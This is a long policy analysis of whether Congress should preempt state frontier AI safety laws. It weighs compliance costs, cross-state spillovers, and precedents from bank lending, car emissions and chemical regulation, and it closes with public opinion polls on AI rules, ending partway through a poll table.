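Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's safety work costs $5 million and filing under each law costs $200,000. Complying with three matching state laws would cost $5.6 million, compared with $5.2 million for one national law. The $400,000 difference is less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for any company large enough to face the heavier duties. If the three states required separate safety programs, the total would be $15.6 million, and a national rule would save $10.4 million. With 50 matching state laws, filing alone would cost $10 million, twice as much as the safety work. The complaint about a patchwork is therefore weak for three similar laws, but it would become stronger if many more states set up their own reporting offices, even if they all copied California.

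If Congress displaced Illinois's audit requirement and required no audits of its own, developers would save the auditors' fees, but that saving would come from removing a duty rather than from making the rules uniform. A national law that required audits, as the FRONTIER Act would, might not save developers those fees at all. Estimates of what preemption would save should therefore separate savings from removing duties from savings from uniform rules.

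*s* is probably small. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers preparing for the Illinois law to start from the documents they wrote for California and New York. All three states accept the system cards or model cards that companies already publish with new models, if the cards contain the required information. The most repetitive task may be summarizing the risks from internal use. Each state expects a summary every three months unless the developer sets or agrees on another schedule, so a developer might file twelve a year, probably with much the same text.

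New York and Illinois will also divide the cost of running their programs among large developers. Illinois's emergency agency must estimate its program's annual cost, and the first bills it sends developers should provide one of the few hard numbers in this debate. Those bills will cover only the state's expenses, not what companies spend on staff, testing or auditors.

The amount the laws add to *F* is harder to estimate. The California and New York legislatures found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them give enough information. If a company would have done the work anyway, the law adds little. Legislatures have a reason to describe their own laws as modest, but CSIS also cites University of Oxford research finding that company frameworks closely match the EU code.

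Outside ratings suggest that companies' actual practice is weaker. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the best company 34 percent. A company with poor practices would have to spend more to manage these risks well, but could spend much less if states accepted vague frameworks. Low compliance costs may therefore partly reflect how little a law requires.

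The laws also do little to delay a release, and delay is the burden that matters most to the argument about China. A developer may publish its report on a new model on the day it releases the model, and no state official has to approve either. Illinois's audit checks yearly compliance and is not a condition of release. New York and Illinois do, however, bar a large developer from operating without a current filing of its ownership and contact details. A company's framework might commit it to time-consuming testing, but the company writes that commitment itself.

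Developers' own statements are weak evidence on cost. Altman made his remark about 50 sets of rules before any of the three laws existed, and he was describing a hypothetical future. Anthropic's proposal would require large developers to disclose their safety practices, and 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments. These show that some developers find such duties acceptable, but not how much the duties cost. A leading company may also support a rule it already follows because the rule would cost its rivals more.

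CSIS warns that duties on auditors could discourage the small groups of independent researchers who now test models. This may be less of a problem in Illinois, where the law's penalties apply to developers and not auditors.

### The cost of all state AI laws together

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills, and CSIS says states have introduced hundreds in the past few years. A bill imposes no duties until it becomes law, though companies may pay people to track it or lobby against it. Of the six frontier bills that CSIS compared, three have become law, Newsom vetoed one, and two were still pending in June 2026. CSIS chose those six for comparison, so they don't show how many frontier bills exist or how often AI bills pass.

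Counting only enacted laws can also mislead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Virginia passed a bill in 2026 that directs a state commission to study outside verification of AI models. Connecticut now requires employers that announce mass layoffs to say whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI. A count would treat both laws as equal to Illinois's audit mandate, although Virginia's costs developers nothing directly and Connecticut's mostly concerns companies that do not build AI.

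Different state AI laws also impose costs on different companies. A small firm that only sells hiring software pays nothing to comply with the frontier laws, so replacing them would save it nothing. A broad moratorium might remove much of the total cost of state AI laws, but that total is not evidence of what a narrower preemption bill would save.

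## Whether one state's rule binds people in other states

Differing rules cost companies money, but a state's choice can also affect people who live elsewhere. If California told developers how to train their models, someone in Ohio would probably use a model trained that way. If Ohio required nothing, a developer there might release a model that helps someone attack a hospital in California. Economists call both effects spillovers. Supporters of a single national rule complain mainly about the effects of strict states' rules on other states. The danger from lax states is also a reason for a national rule, though a strict one.

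### When local decisions work best

The economist Wallace Oates's 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism* gives the standard account of when decisions should be made locally. His decentralization theorem applies to a public good that benefits only local residents and that a local government can supply as cheaply as the central one. If each local government chooses the efficient level for its own residents, the result is at least as good as any single level the central government could impose on everyone. A single level can't suit both places if their residents want different amounts, and it has no advantage if they want the same amount.

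The theorem also assumes that the central government must treat every place alike. If Congress could write a well-judged rule for each state, federal control would cause no loss. Revesz (1997) explains in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* that federal rules are usually uniform in practice because tailoring them would require "a staggering amount of information" about local wants, benefits and costs.

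Oates (2001) uses pollution to illustrate the theorem's limits in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*. Drinking water nearly meets the theorem's conditions, because its quality matters almost entirely to the people who drink it. He cites a study of a uniform federal standard for one group of contaminants, under which households on the smallest water systems lost an estimated $650 or more a year, since treatment costs far more per household in small systems. Carbon dioxide is the opposite case. A ton of it does the same damage wherever it comes from, so no local government can protect its residents by acting alone. Most pollution falls between these two cases. A dirty river, for example, harms both the towns on its banks and the state downstream. Oates thinks such cases may call for central action, but that the same standard everywhere will rarely be the best result.

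Catastrophic risk from a frontier model crosses state lines, as carbon dioxide does. An engineered virus would reach Ohio whether its maker got help from a model trained in Texas, California or another country, so an act of Congress would not fully solve the problem either. The harm from a tool that screens tenants for a landlord in Columbus is mostly local, like the harm from contaminated drinking water.

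### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the way strict rules in a large market spread to other places. His main example is car emissions. The Clean Air Act let California set stricter standards than the rest of the country, and carmakers complied because they needed the state's customers. *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022) reports that Californians spent about one of every eight consumer dollars in the country in 2020. A company that doesn't want to build two versions of a product may build every unit to California's standard. It may also want the same standard at home. In the 1970s, German carmakers that sold heavily in California pressed European officials for rules close to the state's.

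Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, list four conditions that make a strict market's rules likely to spread to a lax one. The strict market is large compared with the lax one, its rules are significantly stricter, complying costs little compared with the value of selling there, and the rules govern the product rather than the process that makes it. Steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one, so a mill has no commercial reason to adopt another country's furnace rules.

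The evidence is strongest for cars. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with the effect in developing countries' car exports to places with stricter emission standards. In *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied the cost of reducing all kinds of pollution in each American state from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. Cars may therefore be an unusually good example of the effect.

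Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* applies the term to SB 53, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned, describes state AI policy as having "national ripple effects". When Illinois copied California's definitions, its own legislators voted for them, and Illinois voters can remove those legislators. The complaint that one state's rule binds people elsewhere concerns companies that apply California's rule in states that never adopted it. In an interview with the libertarian magazine Reason, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation, compared this to a laboratory accident: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment."

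California can also influence companies as a customer. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) reports that Newsom's order on how the state buys AI may have little legal force, but that policy experts expect companies to adjust to it because they want the state's business. The White House recommendations and the FRONTIER Act would let states keep setting rules for their own purchases, so some of this influence would survive preemption.

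### Do states race to weaken their rules?

People who worry about lax states often describe a race to the bottom, in which each state weakens its rules to attract business until all of them have weaker rules than their residents want. The usual example is corporate law. A company can incorporate in any state and operate in all of them, so states loosened their rules to compete for incorporation fees, and Delaware won. Many lawyers thought states would similarly compete for factories by tolerating pollution, and they defended federal minimum standards as the remedy.

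The legal scholar Richard Revesz challenged this view in a 1992 article. He argued that a state competing for factories is selling the right to locate there, and asked why competition should be harmful in this market when people welcome it in most others. He relied on a model by Oates and Robert Schwab in which many small jurisdictions compete for investment. Each one tightens its pollution standard until the next improvement would cost residents more in lost wages than they would be willing to pay for it, which is the best outcome for society.

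Revesz accepts that the real world can depart from this model. A large company may get a state to set a standard that is too weak, but a state whose market companies need may set one that is too strict. The theory therefore supports federal maximums as readily as minimums. He also argues that if Congress took over environmental rules, states determined to compete would cut taxes or weaken other protections instead.

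Oates is more cautious about the theory, which he calls inconclusive. States that can tax only mobile capital, for example, have an incentive to set standards that are too weak. But he thinks the evidence gives little support to a race to the bottom. The studies he reviews found no general decline in standards after the Reagan administration moved some environmental responsibilities back to the states in the 1980s. One found that states spent more on reducing pollution when their neighbors did, but did not spend less when their neighbors were lax. However, 88 percent of state environmental officials in one survey said worry about losing industry affected their state's decisions. Companies also respond to differences in rules. One study found that new plants in polluting industries opened at rates 26 to 45 percent higher in areas that already met federal air standards, where they could expect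 gentler regulation.

A race to the bottom over AI rules should be weaker than one over factories, because a developer can't escape most of these rules by moving. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's AI laws apply based on where users are, not where a company has its offices. New York's RAISE Act similarly covers models deployed in the state. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still be bound by both states' laws unless it gave up its customers there. States weakened their frontier bills before passing them, but lobbying explains that better than fear of companies leaving. Revesz treats industry influence as a separate problem and points out that it can affect Congress just as much.

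He does consider spillovers a compelling reason for federal action, provided the federal rule fits the problem. The Clean Air Act limited pollution in each area's air, so a state could comply by letting factories build taller smokestacks that sent their smoke to the next state. The country had two stacks taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold could create a similar loophole.

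### An illustrative model

In a simple model with invented numbers, state A wants AI rules of strictness 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and state B wants 8. Each state loses the square of the distance between the rule it lives under and the rule it wants. If each state lives under its own rule, neither loses anything. Under a uniform rule of 5, each state loses 9, for a total of 18. If companies have to apply the strictest rule everywhere, A lives under a rule of 8 and loses 36.

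So far the model leaves out harm that crosses state borders. Suppose each state also suffers harm equal to *k* times the gap between 10 and the laxest rule in force. The higher *k* is, the more a weak rule in one state harms both.

| Arrangement | Rule in A | Rule in B | Loss from unwanted rules | Cross-border harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 2 | 8 | 0 | 16*k* | 16*k* |
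| Uniform rule of 5 | 5 | 5 | 18 | 10*k* | 18 + 10*k* |
| Floor of 5 that B exceeds | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10*k* | 9 + 10*k* |
| Strictest rule applies everywhere | 8 | 8 | 36 | 4*k* | 36 + 4*k* |

When *k* is zero, separate rules are best, as Oates's theorem predicts. The floor beats separate rules once *k* exceeds 1.5, while the uniform rule beats them only once *k* exceeds 3. The floor protects both states as well as the uniform rule does, and it lets B keep the rule it wants. A more formal study, *Tobin Meets Oates*, reached a similar result for public services when people also care about what residents of other places receive. For a range of such preferences, the most efficient system it analyzed was a national minimum that local governments could exceed.

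The floor has this advantage only if B's stricter rule affects only B. If companies can't follow that rule in B alone, B's rule of 8 governs A as well, and the floor has the same result as applying the strictest rule everywhere. Congress then has to choose between letting B decide for everyone and imposing a ceiling. A ceiling of 5 is better when *k* is below 3, and B's rule is better when *k* is above 3. Someone who thinks that AI rules inevitably affect other states and that weak rules are very dangerous therefore has a reason to prefer California's rule to a federal compromise.

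*Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) finds an exception to the usual view that spillovers favor central control. If local governments would spend more on a public good than the central government would, larger spillovers can strengthen the case for local control, because outsiders share the benefits.

The comparison assumes that Congress sets a uniform rule midway between the two states' preferences, but it could choose a stricter one. When *k* is 3, the best uniform rule is 6.5, which costs 43.5, compared with 48 for a rule of 5. A moratorium with no federal standard would set strictness at 0 and cost 68 + 20*k*, more than any arrangement in the table, though this follows from assuming that both states want some regulation. The model also keeps A's rule at 2 however great the danger. A real state would probably tighten its rule if its own residents were at risk, but would have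 little reason to count the harm to B.

### Training duties, published documents and deployment rules

Rules on how models are trained are the hardest to confine to one state. They are process rules by Vogel and Kagan's test, and process rules usually don't spread, but training also determines what the product can do. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, California's rule changed how farmers kept pigs without changing the pork. Frazier's *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* argues that AI is different because a model trained under one state's rules will differ from one trained under another's. Frazier calls training two frontier models, one for the Bay Area and one for everyone else, "a billion dollar undertaking". Oates makes a similar point about the expense of building 50 variants of a car, though he thinks a country might manage with two.

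Frazier's figure assumes two full training runs. Developers can also adjust a finished model with further training, which costs much less, and could do this for one state's users if the law concerned only how the model answers. But a duty to leave virology papers out of the original training data would change the model for everyone. People in Ohio might lose a better research assistant and gain some protection from a pandemic. Whether they benefited overall would depend on *k*, which people disagree about. The enacted frontier laws contain hardly any duties of this kind, so the best argument about strict states applies mostly to laws that no state has passed.

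Rules that make companies publish documents also affect people in other states, since anyone in Ohio can read a safety framework published under California law, but they impose much less on outsiders. In the numerical example, A's loss of 36 from living under B's rule nearly disappears, while the benefit of B's strictness remains. Ohioans might pay slightly higher prices. Incident reports are less useful to them than published documents because the reports go to officials in another state, who may not pass on the warning.

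Deployment rules are the easiest to confine to one state, because a company can give teenagers there a different chatbot experience from teenagers elsewhere. The advocacy group AFTF objects that most organizations adopt one policy for all users rather than work out who is in California, citing the state's bot disclosure law. This extends California's rule to other states, but the option of treating Californians separately limits the cost to the company. If separating them would cost $100,000 and the company applies the rule to everyone instead, it presumably expects that to cost less. Users elsewhere may still dislike the result, and the company will take account of that only as far as it affects sales.

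The harm from a weak deployment rule often stays in one state too. If Ohio does little to protect children from harmful chatbots, most of the children at risk live in Ohio. Weapons are an exception, because if Ohio alone let chatbots explain how to spread a virus, an attacker could use one there and endanger the whole country. A national minimum makes sense for rules on weapons information, even though companies could easily apply them state by state.

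The two spillovers also partly offset each other. Every developer that sells in California has to follow California's rules, which then protect people in lax states too. If California in effect regulates everyone, as critics complain, Ohio's inaction is less dangerous. This protection mainly fails when a developer avoids customers in strict states altogether, or when a developer's unreleased model is stolen before any state's rules apply to it.

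### Outsiders without a vote

The objection to strict state AI laws is partly about democracy. Many people think that everyone seriously affected by a decision should have a say in it, which philosophers call the principle of affected interests. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025) told a House subcommittee that state rules on AI training would put Americans under "state legislators over which they have no control". He added that a state's size should not give it more authority over the nation. Virginia had about a fifth of the country's population at the founding, but no more right than Delaware to direct national affairs.

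Taken literally, the principle would give outsiders a vote on almost everything. A tax cut in Indiana may draw a factory away from Ohio, but few people think Ohioans should vote in Indiana. A narrower version would cover only people who must obey a law or are seriously harmed by it. Developers must obey SB 53, but it is hard to name a serious harm it does to an ordinary person in Ohio. The objection would be much stronger against a ban on a training method, which could deny that person a useful product.

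The principle also protects people from lax states. A Californian endangered by a developer that Ohio chose not to regulate has no vote in Ohio. In both cases, the principle favors moving the decision to a government that everyone affected elects. It does not determine what that government should decide, or imply that states should have no rules until it does.

Defenders of the state laws reply that people in other states are already represented in Congress, which can override the frontier AI laws if they object. People outside California, New York and Illinois elect 340 of the 435 members of the House and 94 of the 100 senators. Congress has dealt with the same problem before, when it gave California special power over car emissions. Attorneys general from 17 states complained about that power to the Environmental Protection Agency in 2022.

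The reply is weaker where Congress has not acted. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a state law can remain in force even if most of the people it affects want to change it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium in 2025 does not show that people in other states approve of SB 53, because the moratorium would have blocked many other laws too. But Californians who want Congress to set a minimum for states without rules face the same obstacles.

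## What happened when federal law displaced state rules in other fields

Federal policies on banking, car emissions and chemicals offer some evidence of what preemption does, and each is close to one of the main positions on AI. In banking, a federal regulator replaced strict state laws with a light national standard. For cars, Congress let California set stricter rules than the federal ones and later let other states copy them. For chemicals, federal law displaces state restrictions on a substance only when a federal agency acts on that substance.

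### National banks and state lending laws

In 1999 North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory mortgage lending, which includes charging exorbitant fees and making loans without considering whether the borrower can repay. By January 2007, 20 states and the District of Columbia had such laws in force. These laws targeted subprime mortgages, the more expensive loans that lenders make to people with weak credit. A 1994 federal law restricted similar practices, but its price thresholds were so high that it covered only about 1 percent of subprime home loans, according to *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016).

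National banks hold federal charters and answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In January 2004 the office issued a rule exempting them from state laws that "obstruct, impair or condition" their lending. In the OCC (2004) announcement, Comptroller John Hawke argued that differing state laws raised costs, which banks would have to absorb, pass on to customers or avoid by lending less. He also saw "scant evidence" that regulated banks engaged in predatory lending. The rule did include a federal standard, which barred banks from making consumer loans that relied on the foreclosure value of the borrower's property for repayment and restated an existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

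Independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws, but one that became a national bank's subsidiary could avoid them. Wachovia Mortgage had been registered with Michigan since 1997, which required it to pay annual fees, file reports and open its books to state examiners. In 2003 it became a subsidiary of Wachovia Bank and gave up its registration. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the bank. The majority reasoned that registration and inspection by every state would burden a bank's lending just as much when a subsidiary made the loans.

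Michigan's requirements resemble the filing rules that New York and Illinois will apply to frontier developers. But the Court was applying a federal banking statute that had shielded national banks from state inspection since 1864, and no such statute covers AI developers.

### What the exemption did to mortgages

The 2004 rule created a natural experiment because it exempted some lenders from state law but not their competitors. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) used about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006 to compare national banks with independent mortgage companies, in states with and without strong lending laws, before and after the rule. The study counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and it adjusted for credit scores, house prices and local unemployment.

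The clearest effect was on fixed-rate refinancing loans. Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in states without them, but afterward they were only 14 percent lower. Loans from independent companies also got worse in the states with strong laws, but by less. After allowing for that general decline, Ding and colleagues estimate that preemption raised the odds of default by 20 percent. The odds that one of these national bank loans had risky features were also about 66 percent lower in states with strong laws before the rule, but only 50 percent lower by 2005 and 2006.

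The study found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing loans and none on loans to buy a home. The home-purchase result is consistent with state laws having mattered, because many of those laws applied mainly to refinancing. The adjustable-rate result is harder to explain. The published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), reports that the effect was most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing loans. Both versions find that preemption increased risk, but they disagree on which loans it affected most, so the 20 percent figure is weak evidence by itself.

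The data also cover only loans that lenders had sold to private investors as securities and that were still active in December 2006, so loans that failed early are missing. The method assumes that the two kinds of lender would have changed in similar ways without the rule. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) gives a reason to doubt this. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors responded to the rule by offering more loans with interest-only payments and other risky terms that state laws did not restrict. If preemption made the comparison group's loans riskier too, Ding and colleagues probably underestimated its effect.

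Di Maggio and Kermani's study compared counties where national banks made many of the loans with counties where they made few. In states with lending laws, the rule raised annual lending by at least 11 percent. It also reduced delinquencies by about 30 percent during the housing boom, probably because easier credit helped struggling borrowers keep up with payments. In the recession it raised delinquencies by a similar amount, which an evaluation in 2006 would have missed.

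Hawke's successor, John Dugan, gave the best defense of the rule in his testimony to the commission investigating the financial crisis (Dugan (2010), *Statement of John C. Dugan*). He pointed out that national banks made only 10.6 percent of subprime loans from 2005 to 2007. Lenders under state authority made 72 percent of all subprime and other below-prime loans. About 22 percent of the national banks' below-prime loans entered foreclosure, compared with 25.7 percent across the market. Several large banking groups did most of their subprime lending through affiliates that had to follow state law, which they would have been unlikely to do if avoiding that law were a great advantage.

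Dugan was defending his own agency, but his figures make it hard to call preemption a main cause of the crisis. They also show that states with the power to regulate did not always use it well. But they do not show that the exemption was harmless, since a bank's loans can get worse and still be better than a mortgage company's. Ding and colleagues also report that in states with strong laws, the share of high-cost loans made by lenders exempt from those laws grew from 16 percent in 2004 to 46 percent in 2007.

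In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress partly reversed the policy and again applied state law to national banks' subsidiaries, undoing the result in *Watters*. Under the U.S. Code's *State law preemption standards for national banks and subsidiaries clarified*, federal law generally overrides a state consumer finance law only if the state law discriminates against national banks or significantly interferes with their powers. The comptroller must judge state laws case by case, on substantial evidence, and review each decision at least every five years. In May 2026 the OCC (2026) declared that federal law overrides a New York law requiring banks to pay interest on mortgage escrow accounts, along with equivalent laws in 13 other states and territories.

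The 2004 rule is a close precedent for the White House's March 2026 recommendations, which would also replace state laws with a light federal standard. Preemption was safer in banking in one respect, because national banks already had federal examiners, while frontier AI developers have no equivalent supervisor. But states had more to lose in banking, because their lending laws banned harmful loan terms, while their frontier AI laws mostly require disclosure. Researchers could also measure the damage in banking within a few years because hundreds of thousands of borrowers defaulted. A moratorium on AI safety laws could be a bad risk even if no disaster followed for a decade, and if one did follow, state laws might not have prevented it.

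### Two standards for cars

California began regulating car pollution statewide in 1957, and Congress followed in 1965. Carmakers then faced the prospect of different rules in each state, which a federal appeals court later described as "an anarchic patchwork". In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars but made an exception for California. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in her September 2026 opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

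California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive preemption for each set of standards. The state has to determine that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards are inconsistent with a related section of the Clean Air Act. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and, before 2025, had refused only one in full.

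In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's vehicle emission standards, provided that they copied them exactly and gave carmakers two years' notice. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted at least some of them. Because the copies must be exact, carmakers face only two standards, California's and the federal one, rather than the 20 they could have faced if each jurisdiction had written its own.

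The best evidence that this arrangement worked is how much the federal government borrowed from it. The first federal emission standards came largely from California. In 1988, the state required onboard devices that detect faults in emission controls, two years before Congress required them nationwide. Brandeis hoped states would serve as laboratories in much this way. But federal adoption does not prove that a rule was worth its cost. Howell's history of the program does not estimate how much pollution the stricter standards prevented or how much they added to the price of a car, and both estimates would be needed to judge that.

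Supporters of uniform rules have a serious complaint that carmakers must design and certify cars for two regulators. In states that adopt California's standards, the new cars dealers sell must be certified to those standards, so buyers lose some choices that people in other states keep. California also has a lot of influence outside the state, because the states following its standards account for about 40 percent of new car registrations. That influence matters more as the federal and California standards move apart. A carmaker can add a better filter to the cars it sells in some states, but a rule like California's recent one, which would have ended sales of new gasoline-powered cars by 2035, affects what the company invests in for the whole country.

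### The fight over California's waivers

In 2025, Congress voted to revoke the waivers for that 2035 rule and two others. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the other two required truck makers to sell more zero-emission trucks and tightened limits on nitrogen oxides. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel new federal rules quickly and without a Senate filibuster. The EPA had long held that waivers were not rules under that act, but in February 2025 it reclassified the three waivers as rules and sent them to Congress. The Senate's parliamentarian had concluded that the act did not apply, according to *Senate Parliamentarian Confirms California Clean Vehicle Waivers Not Subject to Congressional Review*, a statement from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Congress passed the resolutions anyway, and President Trump signed them in June.

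California and ten other states sued the same day. Judge Haywood Gilliam, who was considering whether to dismiss the case, suggested at a February 2026 hearing that the states' argument was legally untested, but he also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted (Vadum, 2026, *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*).

The EPA sent Congress four older waivers in June 2026 and two more in July. California brought a second suit, and in September Howell ordered the agency to restore the earlier status of the four June waivers while the case continues. Her order does not revive the three waivers that Congress revoked in 2025. The EPA said it was considering an appeal, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*.

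Revoking the waivers has not yet given manufacturers the certainty that supporters of uniform rules promise. The National Law Review describes truck and engine makers that had been preparing to meet California's standards for the 2026 model year and then could not tell whether the state could still enforce them. Federal rules were also changing. ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle* reports that in February 2026 the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger human health, which had been the basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions of those gases since 2010. If California also loses its power to limit these emissions, the country could have uniformity because no government regulates them.

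Frontier AI resembles the car market in several ways. Companies sell much the same product nationwide, making different versions is expensive, California acted early, and other states copied its law. Congress could adapt the Clean Air Act's arrangement by letting each state choose between a federal AI standard and California's. That would prevent a patchwork, but it would also stop Illinois from requiring audits unless California did so first. Since the three frontier laws are already very similar, the small gain in uniformity might not justify losing the Illinois experiment.

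Congress also had reasons to single out California on car emissions, but they don't carry over well to AI. The state had a decade's head start and unusually bad smog, and it still has seven of the country's ten worst areas for ozone. Many frontier developers have their headquarters there, but an engineered pandemic would not threaten Californians more than other Americans. Regulators can also measure what comes out of a tailpipe and compare it with a numerical limit. They have no similar measure of how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe, so it would be much harder to decide whether one state's AI rules were "at least as protective" as the federal ones.

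The waiver fight gives states a more practical reason to be wary of depending on federal permission. California's authority lasted for half a century because administrations of both parties kept approving it. A floor written into a federal AI statute would be more secure than a right to seek an agency's permission, though Congress could still repeal it.

### Chemicals, one substance at a time

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over industrial chemicals, but by the 2010s both industry and its critics wanted to change the law. States had begun restricting chemicals because the federal government did so little. The law firm Akin Gump, which argued for clearer preemption, complained of an "often scientifically questionable quilt" of state rules. Congress reformed the act in 2016 in a compromise that ties preemption to the EPA's work on each chemical.

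The process begins when the EPA designates a chemical already in use as a high priority and starts to evaluate its risks. States may not impose new restrictions on it during the evaluation, a limit known as pause preemption. If the agency finds no unreasonable risk, its decision displaces state restrictions on the chemical. If it does find one, the pause ends and states can act again while the agency writes a federal rule, as K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016) explains. Once the agency issues that rule, states generally can no longer keep old restrictions or add new ones. Bloomberg Law's *TSCA Preemption* describes this last stage as permanent.

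Federal law displaces state rules only within the scope of the EPA's review. If the agency studies a flame retardant in furniture but not in toys, a state would lose its power over the chemical in furniture but could still ban it in toys. States can also keep rules identical to the federal ones, and rules they adopt under their air, water or waste laws. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016) adds that preemption never applies to state requirements for reporting, monitoring or disclosure, and that it is never triggered by EPA decisions on new chemicals, about 700 of which enter the market each year.

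Congress also exempted the first ten high-priority chemicals that the EPA reviewed, and most reviews that manufacturers requested, from the pause. The Washington State Department of Health's *Pre-emption question*, a summary written before the next group of chemicals was due in 2019, listed four flame retardants whose earlier federal assessments did not trigger the pause. At that point, the EPA had not yet displaced state law through final action on a high-priority chemical.

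A slow federal agency therefore displaces little state law permanently, but it can delay new state rules while it works. In *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, updated in March 2026, the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future expects federal progress to remain slow. The group thinks Congress took too much power from the states, but it concedes that states can still lead on "many, if not most, chemicals". This is the group's judgment, and no study appears to have estimated how many state rules the pause delayed, whether it increased people's exposure, or how much it saved companies.

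Supporters of uniform rules can still find a good model here. One agency reviews the evidence once, so many states with smaller staffs don't have to repeat the work, and a manufacturer eventually gets an answer that holds nationwide. States give up their power in exchange for an actual federal decision rather than a promise to make one.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would displace state rules before most of its own duties began. A bill closer to the chemicals statute would keep state rules in force until the federal duties began, and might even permanently preserve California's framework requirement. Congress treated state disclosure rules for chemicals as compatible with a national system of restrictions, and most of what SB 53 requires is disclosure. Developers could answer that federal law protected chemical companies from the most expensive state rules, while disclosure rules are the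 main ones AI developers face.

The comparison with chemicals is weakest on timing. A chemical's properties don't change during a review, so a finding about it can stay useful for decades. An AI developer, however, may release several new models while an agency is still evaluating an old one. A pause on state action during each review could last through several generations of models, and a finding that one model was safe would be little evidence that the next one was. Congress could avoid this problem by tying preemption to a duty that applies to every new model, such as incident reporting, rather than to the agency's finding about a particular model.

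## Whether Americans agree enough for a shared standard

A national AI standard would need support from both parties to survive changes of government, as California's power over car emissions did for decades. Majorities in both parties want stricter rules for AI. It is less clear who they want to write those rules, and there is very little evidence about why they want them.

### Support for safety rules

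The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults, conducted from June 16 to July 19, 2026, in which 68 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Eighty percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans gave that answer, while only 8 percent of all respondents said "too much". Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar results from October, when 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation.

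These questions cover AI in general. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is closer to the subject of the frontier laws. On June 10 and 11, 2026, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models and no regulation. Standards were chosen by 78 percent and no regulation by 8 percent. The wording probably widened the margin, because the first option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, and the second put all responsibility on users. Among Democrats, 88 percent supported a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems, as did 83 percent of Republicans.

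The parties differ more in how strongly they feel. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. A Republican legislator who votes against safety rules may therefore disappoint most Republican voters without angering many of them.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 in which 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Navigator Research found that people most trust independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI. This finding offers some support for laws that rely on outside auditors, though respondents may not have had in mind auditors paid by the developer.

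### Who should write the rules

Polls on preemption seem to contradict each other. In November 2025, the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, run with YouGov, found that only 19 percent of voters supported blocking state AI laws. The same month, the technology industry group TechNet found that 75 percent of 1,978 registered voters wanted a single national policy on AI development. Much of the difference comes from the exact questions asked. The table includes TechNet's earlier *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), whose full questionnaire is public. The AI Policy Institute's options are paraphrased.

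| Poll | Respondents | Choice offered | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 3–4, 2025 | 2,065 registered voters | "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | National 71%, states 29% | Little difference |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Voters | Support or oppose a provision in a military spending bill that "would block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | Oppose 57%, support 19%, unsure 24% | Trump voters oppose 43–25, Harris voters 70–14 |
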